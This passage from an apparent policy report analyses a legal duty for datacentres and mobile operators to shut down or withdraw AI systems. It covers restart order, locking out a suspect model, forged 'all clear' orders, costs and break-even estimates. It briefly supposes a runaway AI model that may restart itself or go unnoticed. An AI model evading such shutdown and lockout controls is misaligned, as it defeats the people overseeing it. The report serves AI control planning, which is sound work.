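An operator can ask each business customer whether anyone's safety depends on the service, and require resellers to ask theirs. The answers will be incomplete, so the yearly test of one hall or region, with a phone line for anyone affected, is a better check. In a real shutdown, anyone unexpectedly affected should be able to call someone with the authority to restore a single service.

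### Restarting safely

Neither of the main 2026 proposals sets out a full restart procedure. The order below suits a datacentre after a site shutdown. After a narrower stop, staff can skip the steps for power and cooling.

| Step | Who decides | When to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | The head of the response | Copies of the logs and affected disks are outside the site |
| Authorise the return | The authority that gave the order, with a named director of the operator | Staff have verified a written approval that lists what may restart |
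| Lock out the suspect system | Its tenant or cloud provider, with a second person checking | Its accounts, jobs and automatic restarts are off |
| Restore power and cooling | Facilities manager | Voltage and temperature are steady and the backup supply works |
| Restore network, security, login and storage | Infrastructure manager | Storage checks have finished |
| Admit load in stages | Manager of each service | Errors and waiting times stay normal at each stage |
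| Decide separately about the suspect system | The authority and the operator, after an investigation | The cause is known and a test has shown that the stop works |

Staff should preserve evidence before restarting servers, because servers overwrite logs and temporary files when they start. They should also record the position of each breaker and switch before touching it. If copying every disk would keep a hospital's records offline, staff can copy only the disks that the suspect system used and return the others to service.

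The authority needs to verify a restart order as carefully as a shutdown order, since an attacker whose AI has just lost its servers would gain a lot from a forged "all clear". After a mistaken shutdown, the same official should be able to approve the restart by telephone, with the usual call-back.

The lock that stops a suspect model from restarting has to be in place before the power returns, because cluster software could otherwise restart the model before anyone has logged in. In London in October 2026, Google's cluster software began rescheduling jobs 20 minutes after the data halls regained power, five minutes before the network equipment was back.

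The London restart shows how long the remaining steps can take. Power reached the halls at 8:20 a.m. and the network was back at 8:45. Storage then delayed the restart, because the sudden loss of power had left many devices needing checks and repair. Engineers kept some services off to avoid making this worse. They began admitting customers' traffic at 11:45, and by 1:08 p.m. 99.5% of virtual machines were running. An orderly shutdown should make the storage checks much shorter, which is a good reason to stop jobs in software before opening breakers.

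The Korean centre restarted its shared equipment in a similar order. The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems* reported that precision cooling was working by 5:30 a.m. on 28 September, and that more than half of the network equipment and 763 of the 767 core security devices were running by 7 a.m.

Load should return gradually because requests pile up during a shutdown. If a service normally uses a share *u* of its capacity, stays off for *T* hours, and keeps every request that arrives in the meantime, clearing the backlog takes

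*uT*/(1 − *u*) hours.

A service that normally runs at a share *u* of its capacity and stays off for *T* hours builds up a backlog of *uT* hours of work at full capacity. Only the spare share, 1 − *u*, can be used to clear it. At 80% of capacity, a four-hour shutdown therefore takes 16 hours to catch up from, or eight if half of the waiting requests no longer matter and staff discard them. During its recovery, AWS limited less urgent work so that requests with someone waiting could go first, and it removed the limits in stages.

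For hosted AI, staff should keep the suspect model off while they restore everything else, and watch for its account names and its usual pattern of power use. For operational AI, the network or cooling plant can run on fixed rules until the investigation ends. When the AI returns, it should at first only give advice, which engineers compare with what the fixed rules do. They can then let it control one district or one cooling unit, with the withdrawal procedure ready, before giving it control of the others.

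## What the duty costs

Separate control routes, night staff and yearly exercises all cost money, and published figures cover only part of the total. The UK government's November 2025 impact assessment of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill predates Sobel's new clause 12 and contains no estimate for a shutdown capability. Officials also did not estimate the cost of national-security directions, because they could not predict what a minister would order. The assessment therefore can't be used to check Sobel's claim that the costs are "minimal". The government promised to assess the cost of later rule changes before putting them to Parliament, so a shutdown duty made by regulations should come with its own estimate.

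Officials did estimate the cost of general security. They expected each of 64 datacentre operators to spend about £114,000 once on physical security and £181,000 to £211,000 a year on security staff. Their central estimate for bringing datacentres under the Bill was £149 million over ten years, within a range of £118 million to £214 million. The figures for individual operators come from a survey of other essential services, so they are a rough guide even to ordinary security costs. The UK government estimates that the whole Bill would cost businesses a net £137.7 million a year.

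### Who pays for what

| Cost | Who pays first | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate control routes, meters and isolating switches | Landlord or cloud provider; network operator | Whether the site is new or already full of customers |
| Accounts and software for narrow stops | Tenant or cloud provider | Number of systems to cover |
| Spare capacity for fallback operation | Company that uses the operational AI | How much service must continue |
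| Staff on call | Every company in the chain | The time limit for a stop |
| Tests | Operator, and customers whose work stops | How much live equipment stops, and for how long |
| Contract penalties | Whoever promised the service | Whether a government order excuses the failure |
| Insurance | Operator and its customers | Whether the policy covers government orders |
| False stops | Mostly customers, unless someone compensates them | Who depends on the site |

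The time limit greatly affects staffing costs. The impact assessment uses a wage of £27.20 an hour for an IT professional and adds 22% for overheads. At that rate, keeping one engineer on site around the clock costs about £290,000 a year, before any extra pay for nights. Paying someone to be on call at home costs about £51 a day, or £22,500 a year with overheads if weekdays cost the same as weekends. A 15-minute limit for shutdown would probably require an engineer on site, while a one-hour limit may allow one to be on call at home. In the survey that officials used, 59% of medium and large firms already had staff on call.

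Insurance is the least certain item. Many policies exclude losses caused by government action, or cover them only after physical damage nearby, so an operator should ask its insurer whether its policy covers a shutdown order before relying on it. The examples below leave insurance out.

The best general evidence on the cost of an interruption is the Uptime Institute's survey. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, report that 57% of respondents put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. Only 94 people answered that question, and they were describing accidents at all kinds of datacentre. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk attribute rising costs mainly to the number of businesses that now depend on a single site. They also warn that a power or cooling failure at an AI training site could be expensive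 because of lost work, even if no end user notices.

### A 100-megawatt AI datacentre

A site that draws 100 megawatts in total and rents out AI chips can power about 41,000 Nvidia B200s. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a frontier AI datacentre at its peak draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips do. That leaves about 41 megawatts for the chips, with the rest going to cooling, networking and the other parts of each server. Each B200 draws about one kilowatt, according to kshirol-dev's *Power, Cooling & Energy*, an online teaching guide.

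Rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $7.99 an hour for a B200 rented on demand in November 2026. Customers who commit in advance pay less. The reserved price of the newer B300 was 54% of its on-demand price, and the same discount would put the B200 at about $4.30 an hour. If customers rent 85% of the chips at that price, the site earns about $150,000 an hour, or $1.3 billion a year.

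The accounts of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, provide a check on revenue per megawatt-hour. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), and its active power grew by about 200 megawatts to just over 1,700 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). That is roughly $1,000 per megawatt-hour, or $104,000 an hour for 100 megawatts. A new site should earn more, because CoreWeave's fleet includes older chips and older contracts, and the company raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter.

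The yearly upkeep rests on these assumptions:

- Control routes, meters and switches cost $5 million and last ten years, or $500,000 a year.
- One extra engineer on site around the clock requires five people at $200,000 each, or $1 million.
- Two partial tests each stop a tenth of the chips for four hours, losing $120,000 of income in all.
- One full test stops the whole site for eight hours, including the restart, and loses $1.2 million.
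- Contractors cost $20,000 for each test, and an outside audit costs $120,000 a year.

The three tests cost $1.38 million, and total upkeep is $3 million a year, or about 0.2% of the site's income. The full test is the largest item, but an operator that runs it during maintenance that already requires a shutdown avoids nearly all of the lost income. The partial tests may also cost almost no income, because 15% of the chips have no customer at any given time.

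A site loses $1.8 million during a 12-hour false stop. If it then runs at half capacity for six hours while it restarts, it loses another $450,000, and repeating the 13 minutes of work since the last checkpoint adds about $30,000. The total is about $2.3 million, which would put the stop among the most expensive fifth of the outages in the Uptime Institute's survey.

| Change to one assumption | Cost to the operator |
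|---|---|
| None | $2.3 million |
| Income at CoreWeave's average rate | $1.6 million |
| Every chip rented at the on-demand price | $5.0 million |
| Restart takes 18 hours | $3.2 million |
| Customers receive a credit of 10% of the month's bill | $13.2 million |
| Customers receive a credit of 30% of the month's bill | $35.1 million |

Contract penalties affect the cost estimate more than any other factor. Cloud contracts commonly promise customers a credit when service falls below an agreed level, calculated as a share of the whole month's bill, not just the lost hours. A 12-hour stop reduces a month's availability to 98.4%, low enough to trigger many of these clauses. The base case assumes that a government order excuses the operator from paying. If the contract does not excuse it, one mistaken order could cost more than ten years of upkeep. A legislator can remove this risk by adding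 one sentence that protects operators that obey an order, but their customers would then receive no credits.

The length of the closure matters even more after the first day. The same site would lose $108 million of income if an investigation kept it shut for 30 days.

### A mobile operator

The costs look quite different for an operator with 10,000 mobile cells and an AI that adjusts them. A false stop is cheap if the fallback works. Twelve hours on fixed rules adds about £5,000 to the electricity bill, at the rate used earlier for AI power savings, and staff overtime might add another £10,000.

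The expense comes from staying ready for a shutdown. If fixed rules reduce capacity by 10% and the operator wants nobody to notice at the evening peak, it adds equipment to the busiest 500 cells. At £40,000 per cell, this comes to £2 million a year over ten years, plus £1 million a year for power, rent and maintenance. Keeping one extra engineer on duty around the clock and 19 more on call at home costs about £720,000 at the impact assessment's rates. Out-of-band access and stored configurations might cost £200,000 a year, and four evening tests £50,000.

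The total is about £4 million a year. Spare capacity makes up three-quarters of it and staff nearly a fifth. The equipment prices are guesses, but the total depends less on them than on what the law requires. If the operator has to keep calls, emergency calls and basic data working, but may let video slow down for an evening, it can do without the spare capacity and spend about £1 million a year. A duty should therefore specify which services must keep working during a withdrawal, because requiring normal service would quadruple the cost in this example and add little to safety.

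### When the benefit exceeds the cost

The duty is worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *f* × *D*.

Here *p* is the yearly chance of an emergency at the site, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *e* is the share of that loss the stop would prevent. On the cost side, *C* is the yearly upkeep, *f* is the number of false stops a year, and *D* is the cost of each.

The share *e* should include only what the duty adds, since any operator can already open a breaker eventually. *D* should include both the operator's losses and its customers', which can be much larger. Donnellan and colleagues cite a ransomware attack that halted Marks & Spencer's online sales for 46 days and cost the retailer an estimated £300 million, or about £6.5 million a day. A customer of that size could lose more from a half-day stoppage than the AI site would, although some of its shoppers would come back later.

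For the 100-megawatt site, we assume *C* is $3 million and *D* is $10 million, including customers' losses. The earlier false-alarm calculation gave ten mistaken site shutdowns a year among 190 sites, so *f* is about 0.05. The right-hand side is then $3.5 million a year. In the table, that figure stays fixed and only the beliefs about emergencies change.

| | Cautious | Middle | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
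| Yearly chance of an emergency at the site (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of the loss averted (*e*) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Loss (*L*) | $500 million | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected saving a year | $0.1 million | $3.2 million | $50 million |
| Cost a year | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Worth it? | No | Just short | Yes |

The cautious and alarmed estimates of savings differ by a factor of 500, even though both use the same costs. The size of the loss accounts for a factor of 20, the chance of an emergency for 10, and the share averted for 2.5. Halving the cost of the duty would change the answer in the middle case but not in the other two. Moving the full test into planned maintenance, which cuts the yearly cost to $2.3 million, would also change the middle answer. The price of switches and exercises therefore matters mainly to people whose beliefs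 about the danger fall between the cautious and alarmed cases.

In a country with 190 such sites, the cautious values imply one emergency about every five years, while the alarmed values imply nearly two a year, each costing $10 billion. Donnellan and colleagues put the losses from the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar at £1.9 billion, so someone who holds the alarmed view expects much worse than that, and regularly. But the duty would still be worthwhile if emergencies were ten times rarer than the alarmed values imply, so considerably less extreme beliefs can also justify it.

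The most pessimistic people give nearly all the weight to unprecedented disasters. Suppose one of them thinks each site has a one in ten million chance each year of starting a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, and that a shutdown would avert half of that cost on average. The expected saving is $5 million per site per year, enough to justify the duty on its own. Nobody could confirm or rule out such a small chance from past incidents. A critic can fairly reply that this reasoning would justify almost any precaution, and people who agree on every other number may still disagree about whether to accept it.

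Exercises can narrow the disagreement about *e*. If they show that staff usually take a week to notice a runaway model, the ability to stop it in 15 minutes will prevent little harm, and the money would do more good if spent on monitoring. The value of *e* at one site also depends on whether other companies can stop their copies of the model.

The UK government's impact assessment includes a simpler version of the break-even test. Officials divided the yearly cost to managed IT providers and datacentres, £120 million, by the average cost of a cyber-attack on a large information company, £1.1 million. The Bill would pay for itself if these companies avoided 109 attacks a year. This method leaves out the cost of mistaken orders, which is reasonable for passwords and firewalls but not for a power to close buildings. It also counts only the attacked company's own losses. By that measure, the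 shutdown duty would have to prevent two or three ordinary attacks a year at every 100-megawatt site to break even, which is very unlikely. The case for covering hosted AI therefore depends on preventing rare, large losses that fall mostly on other people.

Estimating the benefit for operational AI takes less speculation, because an operator uses its fallback whenever the AI fails, the supplier has an outage or a foreign government cuts off access. Suppose a mobile operator has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a failure that would cost £100 million, and a working fallback would avert half of that cost. The expected saving is £2.5 million a year, which justifies the £1 million version of the duty but not the £4 million one.

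### Small operators and shared buildings

Staff costs would be the same at a smaller site. A one-megawatt AI site, the smallest that the UK Bill would normally cover, would earn about $13 million a year at the rates above. Employing the same five engineers would cost nearly 8% of that revenue, compared with less than 0.1% at the 100-megawatt site. The share would be even higher for a landlord who only rents out space and power, because they earn much less per megawatt.

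A sensible duty would let small operators keep one person on call at home, share a night team with neighbours, and test on a few machines. This is easier to allow in Britain because ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity, according to the UK government. Applying the strictest tests only to those ten would still cover most of the country's computing. Small operators can't be exempt altogether, because anyone planning to misuse a model would then have a good reason to rent from one. Being able to suspend an account and answer the telephone at night is a reasonable minimum for every operator.

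In a shared building, the company that pays for better switches often isn't the one that benefits. Suppose shutting down the whole building by mistake costs its occupants $10 million, while cutting off one tenant costs $500,000. With 0.05 mistaken orders a year, switches that can cut off one tenant at a time save an average of $475,000 a year, so they are worth installing if they last ten years and cost less than about $4.75 million. But most of that saving goes to the other tenants, so the landlord will install the switches only if the law requires them or it can recover the cost through the rent. A regulator should also accept one test for the whole building, because separate tests by the landlord, the cloud provider and each large tenant might interrupt the same customers on different days.

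### Compensation as an incentive

If nobody pays for a mistaken order, the official who gives it has little financial reason to check the evidence carefully. Compensation from public funds would put the cost in that official's budget. At $10 million for each mistaken shutdown and the error rates assumed earlier, closing a site after every alarm would cost the government $100 million a year. Suspending the suspect account first would cut that to about $5 million, plus a small amount for the suspensions. A finance ministry would probably press for suspending accounts first.

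Full compensation may make an official hesitate in a real emergency for fear of a large bill, and it gives the operator less reason to restart quickly. A workable compromise might be to pay only operators that had passed their tests, and to cover about 80% of their proven losses up to a limit. They would be paid whether or not the official acted reasonably at the time. Innocent customers should have their own claim, because the operator may never pass its compensation on to them.

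A shutdown exposes customers who have paid in advance, because they can't simply withhold payment for a closed site. Global Data Center Hub reports that in the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave's customers increased the amount they had paid in advance by $2.1 billion, and that the company expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

Debt makes long closures harder for operators too. CoreWeave's interest bill for the quarter was $846 million, more than double its adjusted operating income of $379 million. A company in that position could absorb a 12-hour stop at one site, but a 30-day closure would lose it $108 million, more than a quarter of that quarterly income, and interest would still be due. A quick way to reverse a mistaken order may therefore be worth more to it than a generous payment two years later.

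### Where companies build

The cost of shutdown equipment alone is very unlikely to drive datacentres abroad. Building costs in 2025 were about $12.0 a watt in London, $11.6 in Frankfurt and $13.3 in Silicon Valley, according to figures from the consultancy Turner & Townsend cited in Nasni Consultants' *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits*. A 100-megawatt site has about 71 megawatts of computing equipment, so building it in London instead of Frankfurt would cost roughly $29 million more. The shutdown equipment is assumed to cost $5 million, about a sixth of that difference.

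The cost is also small compared with ordinary price rises. The shutdown equipment would add about 0.6% to the cost of a London building, and less if the designer includes it from the start. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* found that the cost per watt of a traditional datacentre rose by 5.5% in 2025, and noted that extensive global benchmarks for AI sites did not yet exist. In its survey, 60% of respondents expected AI sites to become 5% to 15% more expensive to build in 2026, according to Global Construction Review. Companies already accept much larger cost differences between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt datacentre costs about $4 billion to build in the United States and $2.4 billion in China, excluding servers.

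The risk of an arbitrary closure could matter more, because it affects the cost of borrowing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the full capital cost of an AI datacentre, including chips, at about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $3 billion for 100 megawatts. For comparison, CoreWeave planned to spend up to $6 billion equipping a Pennsylvania site that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 300, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Reports Record Q3 Results* (2025). If lenders and investors demanded just 0.1 percentage points more each year because a minister might close a datacentre, financing $3 billion would cost an extra $3 million a year, as much as the entire upkeep of the shutdown capability in the example. A government that wants both the duty and the investment should therefore put at least as much effort into clear grounds for an order, fast appeals and compensation as into keeping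 the equipment cheap.
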